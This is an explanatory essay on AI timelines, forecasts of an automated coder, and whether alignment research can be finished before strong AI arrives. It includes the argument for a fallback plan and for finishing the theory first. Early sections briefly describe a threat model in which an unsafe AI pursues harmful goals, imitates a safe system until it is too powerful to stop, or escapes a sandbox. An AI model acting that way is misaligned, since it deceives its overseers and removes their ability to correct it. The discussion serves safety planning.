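# AI timelines and whether safety research can finish in time: the case for a fallback plan

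## The question and the terms it uses

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. AI safety research is the work of making sure that systems at that level do not cause a catastrophe. Since the 2000s, researchers have asked whether the safety work can be good enough before someone builds the AI that needs it, and what to do if it can't. The answer depends on when that AI will be built and when the safety work will be good enough. Both dates are uncertain. Forecasters disagree widely about the first, and the second depends on what one accepts as good enough.

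The question concerns strong AI, meaning AI at least as capable as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work, and takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is hard if it takes days or months and soft if it takes years. A soft takeoff would give researchers some years to work with human-level systems before they faced anything much stronger, so part of the safety work could wait until those years. In a hard takeoff, they would have only the safety work finished before it began.

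Strong AI may not arrive on a single day. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expects that, without effective regulation, a gradual, messy run of improvements will blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. "The date of strong AI" is therefore shorthand for a period whose start and end people will argue about.

### Where the question came from

People worried about controlling intelligent machines before any organization was devoted to the problem. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and a 1965 paper in which I. J. Good called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity would need, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute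 (MIRI) in 2013.

The institute's first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, though Yudkowsky did not at first think friendliness would be hard. Wei Dai recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that Yudkowsky's original idea was to reach AGI as fast as possible and trust it to have good values by default. Around 2003 the institute began working on how to give an AI those values. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) gives the new mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and records a disagreement between Yudkowsky and a colleague over whether MIRI itself should try to build such an AI.

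*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term Friendly AI for AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and that benefits humans without harming them. The term describes how the AI behaves and does not imply that it has human feelings of friendship. It also covers systems far beyond human level, so safeguards cannot rely on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed. Friendliness research was the usual name for this work in the 2000s and early 2010s. People now call it alignment research.

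The case for finishing safety research before advanced AI arrives starts from a claim that Karnofsky (2012) summarized as an outsider in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The things humans value are a tiny subset of the things an AI could pursue, so its goals will be harmful unless someone takes great care over them. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI could cause this harm without malice, since it may have other uses for the resources humans need to survive. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was too powerful to stop. They also argued that if hardware were plentiful, the first AI able to do AI research as well as people might run many fast copies of itself and reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures.

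The argument depends most on the step about speed, because without it people could do some of the safety work after strong AI arrived. The same authors had little confidence that human-level AI would come within a few decades, but they could not rule it out and thought a safety strategy should allow for it. People disagreed early on about whether the theory could be ready in time. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued about this with Yudkowsky in 2008.

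### What would count as finished

The institute's early standard was close to formal safety, which is safety argued by mathematical proof from a stated specification. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, called for systems with human-friendly values that they "provably retain" while improving themselves. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues hoped for guarantees about what an agent is trying to do, but thought guarantees about the results were out of reach. They gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could tell from its code that it would beat Kasparov, but inspecting the code might show that it searches for winning positions.

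Heuristic safety refers to measures that seem to work, based on tests or reasoned judgment, but have not been proven to. The phrase comes from an argument in January 2013. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala asked the Singularity Institute to put some effort into imperfect safeguards for imperfect systems, such as tools for confining an AI in its early stages. Yudkowsky replied that "heuristic safety" was far harder than they imagined. Fox and Sotala also pointed out that a proof does not provide certainty, because both the proof and the program built from it can contain mistakes. A cryptography research assistant who joined the discussion had seen a theorem in a major journal turn out to be false after a student tried to implement it.

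Both kinds of safety provide assurance, in different amounts. Assurance is how strongly the available evidence justifies the belief that a system will not cause catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript in which Yudkowsky and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt disagree about how much assurance testing can provide. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees when their assumptions hold. If a thousand draws from a barrel have gone well, and the next draw really does come from the same barrel, he would put its chance of failure below one in a thousand. But he thought a superintelligent system would operate in conditions that no earlier test had sampled, and he did not believe testing could provide even 90 percent assurance. Steinhardt agreed that superintelligence would take far more work than a Mars rover, but did not want that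 work to rest entirely on theorem-proving.

Fox and Sotala asked for a fallback plan, which is a set of measures prepared in advance in case strong AI arrives before the preferred safety work is done.

The safety date is therefore the date on which assurance reaches some chosen level, and a finished theory is not enough if nobody applies it. In 2001 Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence needed to invent a theory of friendliness from the intelligence needed to apply it, and both from what it takes to accept that friendliness is necessary. The people leading AI development have to accept that friendliness is necessary and be able to apply the theory, regardless of who invents it.

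### The schedule as a probability

A is the time until someone builds strong AI, and S is the time until the safety work is good enough. The schedule is the probability that S is less than A. An example with invented numbers, which are not a forecast, shows how this probability behaves.

Suppose each time follows an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of arrival in the coming year, if it has not happened yet, is always the same. Suppose also that the two times are independent. Each then has a constant rate of arrival, equal to ln 2 divided by its median, and the chance that safety comes first is its share of the two rates added together. In terms of the medians m(A) and m(S), this works out as:

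P(S < A) = m(A) / (m(A) + m(S))

If the median time is 5 years for AI and 15 years for safety research, safety research finishes first with probability 5/20, or 0.25. Doubling the speed of safety research cuts its median to 7.5 years and raises the probability to 5/12.5, or 0.40. If safety research keeps its original speed and the AI median moves from 5 years to 15, the probability rises to 15/30, or 0.50.

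Only the ratio of the medians matters here, so tripling the speed of research would have the same effect as tripling the time available. Reaching 0.90 confidence would take research 27 times as fast, or an AI median of 135 years. Slowing AI and safety research by the same factor would leave the probability unchanged. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggested that slow growth might improve the chance of Friendly AI (FAI), but a commenter objected that if a weak economy slows all research equally, it only postpones the result.

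The model is wrong in at least two important ways. First, the dates are not independent. Better AI tools can speed up safety research, and some safety research makes AI more capable, so the two dates often move together. Other factors move only one date. Yudkowsky reasoned in 2001 that growing computing power makes AI easier to build but leaves the theory of friendliness about as hard as before, so it brings forward only the date when AI arrives.

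Second, "finished" is a matter of degree. Partial safety work that is ready on time may be worth more than complete work that is late, and a single probability of finishing first does not reflect this.

### Serial and parallel work

Another fault of the exponential assumption is that it gives the safety work some chance of being complete next month, however many steps remain. Some research is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before. Other research is parallel, so more people can share it and finish sooner. Whether more money can make up for a lack of time depends on the mix of the two.

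Yudkowsky's 2013 argument about growth rested on this distinction. He thought the most likely reason for failing to get Friendly AI was how much of the research had to be done in sequence, especially the theory of how a system could improve itself while keeping its goals. He thought friendliness work was more mathematical and more dependent on insight, whereas a team that ignored safety could patch pieces together and rely on raw computing power. He would have preferred a default deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. In 2001 he had expected friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours of the rest of an AI project. The two views are compatible, since work that needs few programmer-hours can still take decades if it has to be done in order.

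Nate Soares, also of MIRI, later illustrated the idea with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*, in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people would finish them in five years. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces that nobody can speed up, so the whole job takes at least 25 years however many researchers work on it. If strong AI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal because alignment would not be finished in time, even if that work completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

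Serial steps also change the earlier illustration. If the median time to finish safety research is still 15 years but ten of those years are strictly serial, extra researchers speed up only the remainder, which has a median of 5 years.

| Invented case | All safety work can go faster | Ten years are serial |
|---|---|---|
| AI median 5 years, safety median 15 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Research twice as fast, where it can be | 0.40 | 0.17 |
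| AI median moved to 15 years | 0.50 | 0.47 |

If safety research needs ten years of work that must be done in sequence, and the median estimate for the arrival of strong AI is five years, no amount of hiring can raise the probability of finishing in time above 0.25, because that is the chance that strong AI takes more than ten years to arrive. Delaying strong AI raises the probability much more than hiring does.

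It is still unclear how serial safety research is. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that institutions such as peer review already turn a lot of naturally serial work into parallel work. Another commenter, on Soares's post, objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineering parallelizes well, as wartime shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers become useful only after someone has worked out how to solve it in principle. A further commenter doubted that a full theory was necessary and suggested that practical methods that work for current systems might be enough, especially if those systems could then help with the next ones. An answer in the thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as apparently rejecting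 the claim that safety research is less parallelizable. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* draws the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky, arguing that economic progress should make work in a given area less parallel, which would favor projects that are hard to divide among many people.

Much of this depends on how much theory safety needs. Someone who thinks it needs a new science will expect long chains of research steps that must be done in order, unlike someone who thinks it needs a lot of careful testing.

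AI development also has serial steps. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some computations in experiments must wait for earlier ones, and that a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and combine what they find. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to divide work among them. He expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share everything, but there would still be a limit to how far they could divide the work. His argument is about technological progress in general, but it also applies to safety research, where a sudden supply of AI researchers would help only to the extent that the work can be divided. Researchers have barely studied how large this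 effect is. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem to see when the extra agents start duplicating work.

### Five views

People who accept that the safety work may be late disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the institute wanted to finish the theory first, because they thought looser methods would fail once an AI began rewriting itself. Fox and Sotala wanted imperfect safety measures ready as a fallback while work on the theory went on. Others would have AI systems do much of the research, so that progress toward strong AI also speeds up the safety work. Supporters of a slowdown would deliberately reduce the pace of AI development so that strong AI arrives later. Others would limit any delay, because strong AI might cure diseases and avert other dangers, and people go without those benefits until it arrives.

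## How soon strong AI is expected, and which date to plan for

The five views call for work that would take different amounts of time. Finishing the theory might take decades, whereas some imperfect safeguards could be ready within a year. Published forecasts of strong AI are consistent with either timescale. As of August 2026, the AI Futures Project's website listed forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AI as November 2028. That spring, a panel of AI experts gave a median of 2050 for a somewhat different milestone. Part of the gap comes from the different definitions, and the rest comes from disagreement about whether fast progress on measurable tasks will carry over to everything else.

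### Forecasting from the speedup in coding

No existing measure of AI ability extends to strong AI, so the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, starts with an earlier milestone, the automated coder. A leading AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Coding is a large part of AI research, so an automated coder could speed up the company's progress toward strong AI.

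*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when the automated coder will arrive from three trends: how much AI speeds up software engineers, the leading AI company's revenue, and the length of tasks AI can complete. The full model links each trend to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

They give the most weight to the speedup, which they call coding uplift. An uplift of 2x means that engineers with AI work twice as fast as they would without it. Since an uplift of 1x means no speedup at all, the forecasters track uplift minus one and assume that it doubles at a steady interval. If u is the uplift today, v the uplift at the automated coder and d the doubling time, then:

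wait = d × log2((v − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x today and will be 20x when the automated coder arrives, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at automated coder | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
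|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | February 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |

The threshold makes little difference, since using the 32x threshold from the group's full model adds only four months. Today's uplift matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in an experiment, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its own staff in April 2026 and got an average of 4x.

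The doubling time has the weakest support. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. The two surveys are also hard to compare, since the earlier one covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who had the impression that uplift grows more slowly.

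A reader of the group's blog raised the more basic objection that how much AI speeds up a programmer may be poor evidence of whether it can work without one. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much is left to automate. The reader answered that giving an AI one component to write is very different from a manager asking it to plan and build the whole system. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, has a related worry that AI's alignment and its ability to judge what is true could improve more slowly than its narrow technical skill. Those would then become the limiting factors, and the uplift trend would slow.

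Revenue is easier to observe but less directly related to what the forecasters want to predict. It has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale and has been rising by about 15 points a year. Several readers distrusted the revenue trend because a company can sell more of the same AI without getting any closer to replacing its engineers.

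According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three trends, which made him more confident. But he supplied the estimates for all three himself, and the group concedes that its members may have favored inputs that confirmed what they already believed, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be. Each forecaster then used their own judgment to adjust the combined result.

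| Automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on the earliest date the automated coder could arrive, but their latest dates are forty years apart. Eli Lifland allows for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He made a similar allowance in 2025 for a slightly stronger milestone, choosing 2030 when his model's median was December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 was closer. The model gave a 70 percent probability of an automated coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60 percent. Lifland guessed that the biggest reason Kokotajlo expects it sooner, apart from the explicit inputs, is a difference in intuition about where progress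 in coding agents leads.

All of these dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, as in the group's AI 2040 scenario, the dates will be later.

An automated coder is also not yet strong AI. METR (2026) models research output as code and non-code work combined, with a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

If AI speeds up only coding, total research output rises by the coding speedup raised to the power β, where β is the share of time researchers spend on coding. If researchers spend half their time coding, a 20x coding speedup makes research about 4.5 times as productive, because people still have to choose the experiments and interpret them. The time from an automated coder to strong AI depends mostly on how quickly AI acquires that judgment, which forecasters call research taste. Kokotajlo's median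 dates for the two are one year apart.

### What time horizons measure

The third trend has had the most public attention. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined an AI model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A ten-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works, and it does not mean that the model can do half of all ten-hour jobs.

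The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 6.2 doublings away and would arrive in autumn 2028.

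However, a company that wanted to do without its engineers would need AI that succeeds more than half the time. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need a one-year horizon at 80 percent success. As of May, METR's longest horizon at that success rate was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching one year would take another 9.3 doublings, which would last until early 2029 at 3.6 months each. This trend gives a date in 2027 only if the doublings speed up.

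Some speeding up is plausible. Someone who can do a two-year project may need few new skills to do a four-year one, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. But METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing only the parameter for this speedup in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It proposes a model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons.

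Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any extrapolation of this kind. He argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same increase in heat. A benchmark score or time horizon is related to ability but is not the same thing, so a smooth curve in the measure may hide a jump or plateau in ability. His argument applies equally to claims that progress has stalled. It weakens forecasts of coding uplift less, because employers care about the speedup itself.

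METR's tasks also favor work that a computer can check. In its November update, METR added some tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks like these, but from a lower level than in coding.

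Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use their own AI systems show much shorter task lengths than METR's trend predicts. The length of task that AI completed with 80 percent success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. That record covers only a few months at one company, and employees may not give AI the longest tasks it could handle. Still, it is evidence about the work forecasters most want to know about, and it favors the later dates in the table above.

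### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median forecasts for years, so there is a record of how they have changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their dates for AGI, by which they mean strong AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
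| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both moved later during 2025. Lifland cites corrections to their model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new version of the model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed that partly automated research would speed up less.

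In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons that began in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon required from three years to one. The August update moved both medians earlier again. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many other people to expect strong AI sooner, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

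Revisions of two or three years in either direction are normal even for people who forecast AI full-time. In late 2022, Kokotajlo's median was between four and five years away. By April 2025 it was about three years away, by January 2026 it was nearly five again, and by August 2026 it was a little over two. Someone who planned around his 2022 median would have expected to run out of time by 2027. Concluding in late 2025 that the date would keep receding would also have been a mistake, because within months it moved closer again.

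The group has also graded its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells a detailed story in which AI automates coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence within that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year and their medians were later, but newspapers often treated 2027 as a confident prediction.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July, and the August update gives a range of 70 to 90 percent. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted an automated coder within 1.75 years. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, this would take 2.33 years, until about the middle of 2027. The group's least accurate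 numerical prediction was about public concern over AI, which barely rose in the survey they had chosen to measure it. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened.

### What a wider panel expects

People who forecast AI for a living may be drawn to the work because they expect strong AI soon. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a broader group that includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026.

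The survey counts a system as AGI if it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

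Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chances are lower. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

This definition makes the date later in some ways. It excludes a system that could do a top AI researcher's work at ten times the cost, and one that a company kept for internal use, though either could begin a takeoff. Panelists also have to notice and agree that the definition has been met. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique of an earlier LEAP survey, argues that asking what panelists will conclude is different from asking how likely an event is, and that some respondents probably confused the two. The definition also makes the date earlier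 in one way, because it requires only 90th-percentile performance, while the definition of strong AI requires matching the top experts.

These definitions cannot explain a gap of twenty years or more, so much of it must be real disagreement, and the panel's recent record is a reason to trust its forecasts less. Experts and superforecasters expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured more than three hours before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of progress and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, because what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

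The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Someone who underestimated AI progress in mathematics and coding may still be right about strong AI. Epoch AI, a research group, examined predictions for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most benchmarks. Those who expected such machines by 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, but they were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later. Someone can also expect fast progress on benchmarks and still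 have long timelines, because they doubt that the scores mean much. A year or two of benchmark results therefore cannot settle the disagreement. Results on open-ended work would be more informative, but that evidence is more limited.

### Ability and its effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of the evidence for fast progress. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. For example, a hospital with a better diagnostic system still has to decide who checks its output and who is liable for its mistakes, and then retrain staff, and better software does not make those steps much faster.

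They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, an AI that writes nearly all of a company's code might still be poor at deciding what the company should try next. They advise reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI risks. The exact date of strong AI matters less to them than to the AI Futures Project, because they expect there to be time to adapt between a new ability and its consequences.

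METR's results on judgment fit this view, and Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, was not surprised by them. The economic figures fit it too, since AI has not yet had large effects on overall output or employment. Revenue is harder to reconcile with it. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold during 2025, to about twice what the 421 forecasters had expected, so customers are adopting AI faster than even enthusiasts predicted.

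Slow adoption gives safety researchers more time if the danger comes from AI running hospitals, banks and armies. It helps less if the danger comes from AI doing research inside the company that built it, because only that company has to adapt, and AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone else. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan therefore give good reasons to expect the economy to change gradually, but weaker reasons to expect the first system that could cause a catastrophe to arrive late.

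### Which date to plan for

The priority of each possible date for strong AI should be its probability multiplied by how much extra work would help if strong AI came then. An unlikely date can deserve the most attention if work aimed at it would make an unusually large difference. With forecasts this far apart, simply preparing for the median year would therefore be a mistake.

Early dates have such an advantage, because few people will have worked on the problem by then. Take a field of 1,000 researchers that grows by 20 percent a year (the numbers are invented). The field will have done about 4,000 person-years of work if strong AI arrives in 3 years, and about 205,000 if it arrives in 20. Suppose each doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success. One extra person-year then raises that chance about 51 times as much in the early case, so early arrival would deserve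 more attention even if it were only a tenth as likely.

That comparison assumes the extra person does safety research now. The same person could instead train or recruit others, who would then recruit more. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts work by when it does the most good. Work that makes the field larger or its members more capable should come early, since its results have longer to accumulate. So should research that has to be done in sequence, and choosing the field's direction, which becomes harder to change later. Work on the details of a particular danger is better done close to the time it arises, because it is hard to see clearly far in advance what the problem will require.

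Ord's point about growth can reverse the result. Suppose a year spent recruiting produces nothing useful within 3 years, but its benefits otherwise grow by 20 percent a year, as fast as the field itself. After 20 years, that year of recruiting is equivalent to 38 person-years, which makes up for most of the factor of 51. Direct research is then the better use of the year only if early arrival is at least 73 percent as likely as late arrival. If the benefits of recruiting grow by just 10 percent a year, they reach fewer than 7 person-years, and direct research is better as long as early arrival is at least 11 percent as likely as late arrival. The right date to plan for therefore depends on both the forecasts and how fast the safety field can usefully grow.

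Researchers who wait will also know more about the systems they need to make safe. A researcher who tried in 2005 to make today's language models safe would have had to guess what they would be like. This is a reason not to prepare in detail for systems that may be decades away. But the closer strong AI is, the more its designs will probably resemble systems that researchers can already study, and the weaker this reason for waiting becomes.

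Some dates may also be so early that extra work would hardly help. In the simple race between two exponentially distributed times, making safety research 10 percent faster adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of finishing first if that chance is 50 percent. If the chance is 5 or 95 percent, the same speedup adds only half a point, so work is most valuable when the outcome is in doubt. Someone should therefore put little weight on 2028 if they think only a complete theory would be enough, because none will exist by then, and much more if they think imperfect measures would help a good deal.

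Planners can justify having something ready by 2028 without first deciding which forecaster is right. Giving Kokotajlo's forecast a one-in-four chance of being correct implies at least a 12 percent chance of strong AI by November 2028. That is about one-seventh of the probability left for all later dates and for never. In the example above, one-seventh is enough to favor direct research if recruiting yields 10 percent a year, but not if it yields 20 percent. One in four seems modest given the panel's record of underestimating progress.

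The field as a whole can prepare for more than one date. An engineer who already works at an AI company can do a lot by 2028 and gains little by waiting. A student who needs four more years of training can contribute almost nothing by then and is better off preparing for the 2030s.

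## The case for finishing the theory first

Someone who plans for strong AI in 2028 has little reason to work on a complete theory of safety, because almost nobody expects one by then. Yudkowsky wanted the theory first anyway, because he thought an AI built without it would almost certainly fail. If he was right, weaker measures that are ready on time would achieve very little.

### Safety as part of the design

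Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards. In the conversation Open Philanthropy published, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about a program's behavior choose a different architecture from those who want it to work with minimal design effort. Muehlhauser expected the fastest route to strong AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, whose structure would not support such guarantees.

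Yudkowsky asked for this level of rigor only in the parts of an AI that choose actions or rewrite the system, where one mistake can permanently change what the AI is trying to do. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, asked whether he would put a statistically trained vision system from Google into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would, if people understood its learning algorithm and it made no policy decisions. He would also accept a mathematical proof from any source that could not break out of its sandbox and destroy the rest of the system.

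In today's language models, a single network, trained as a whole, stores the knowledge and chooses the words and actions, so a designer can't make one small part rigorous and leave the rest alone. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about this way of working, in which people first build a system however they can and then try to put a friendly architecture on top.

Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work people have done, the later in a project they can add safety measures. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but the most persuasion, because builders have to agree to it before they begin.

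If Yudkowsky was right, the theory has to be ready well before strong AI arrives. MIRI (2017) expected that developers could not align most kinds of AI after the fact "without long, multi-year delays". Suppose builders need the theory L years before strong AI arrives. With the exponential distributions used earlier, the chance of having it in time becomes:

P(S + L < A) = 2^(−L / m(A)) × m(A) / (m(A) + m(S))

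If safety has to be part of an AI system from the start, safety research must finish some time before AI arrives, which leaves less time for it. With a median of 5 years for AI and 15 for safety research, the chance that the research finishes before AI arrives is 0.25. If it has to finish at least three years before, the chance falls to 0.16.

### Asking for more than "it might work"

Yudkowsky also believed that people find the flaws in a design only if they hold it to a high standard. When Fox and Sotala asked for imperfect safeguards, he replied that a designer who is content with a 40 percent chance of success will never think hard enough to learn that the real chance is about zero. He advised such designers to pick one small part of the problem and find a solution they could know was right. He suspected they would soon find that adding friendliness to an existing AI is harder than building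 the AI.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes realizing in late 2002 that AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been lethal if they had worked at all. He had known about the risk of a fundamental mistake, but still built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. He concluded that he could make those arguments only because of his ignorance, since someone who doesn't know what makes an AI safe can't estimate how dangerous that ignorance is.

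His standard was high but short of certainty. He wanted a precise definition of friendliness and a "probably computer-assisted" proof that the AI has this property when it starts, assuming its transistors work. He also wanted a formal account of how the AI decides whether and how to rewrite itself. By "precise" he meant a description that tightly constrains what to expect, which a vague idea doesn't do even when it is written in logical symbols.

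His experience is good evidence that a clever person can be badly wrong about a vague design, but weaker evidence that every design without a proof would fail, since nobody built the 1997 design. He bases the stronger claim on what happens when an AI changes itself repeatedly.

### How small risks accumulate

Suppose each change an AI makes to itself has an independent chance e of permanently corrupting its goals. The chance that its goals survive n changes is:

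(1 − e)^n ≈ exp(−en)

Yudkowsky's reply to Fox and Sotala imagined a billion changes. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a corruption, the expected number of corruptions is 1,000. The chance of having none is about exp(−1000), which is a decimal point followed by 434 zeros and a 5.

| Chance of corruption per change | Goals survive 1,000 changes | 1 million changes | 1 billion changes |
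|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99999% | 99.99% | 90% |

Testing could hardly establish a failure rate as low as one in ten billion. If N trials produce no failures, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/N, so they would need about 30 billion trials without a failure. Later changes would also have to resemble the tested ones for the result to apply to them.

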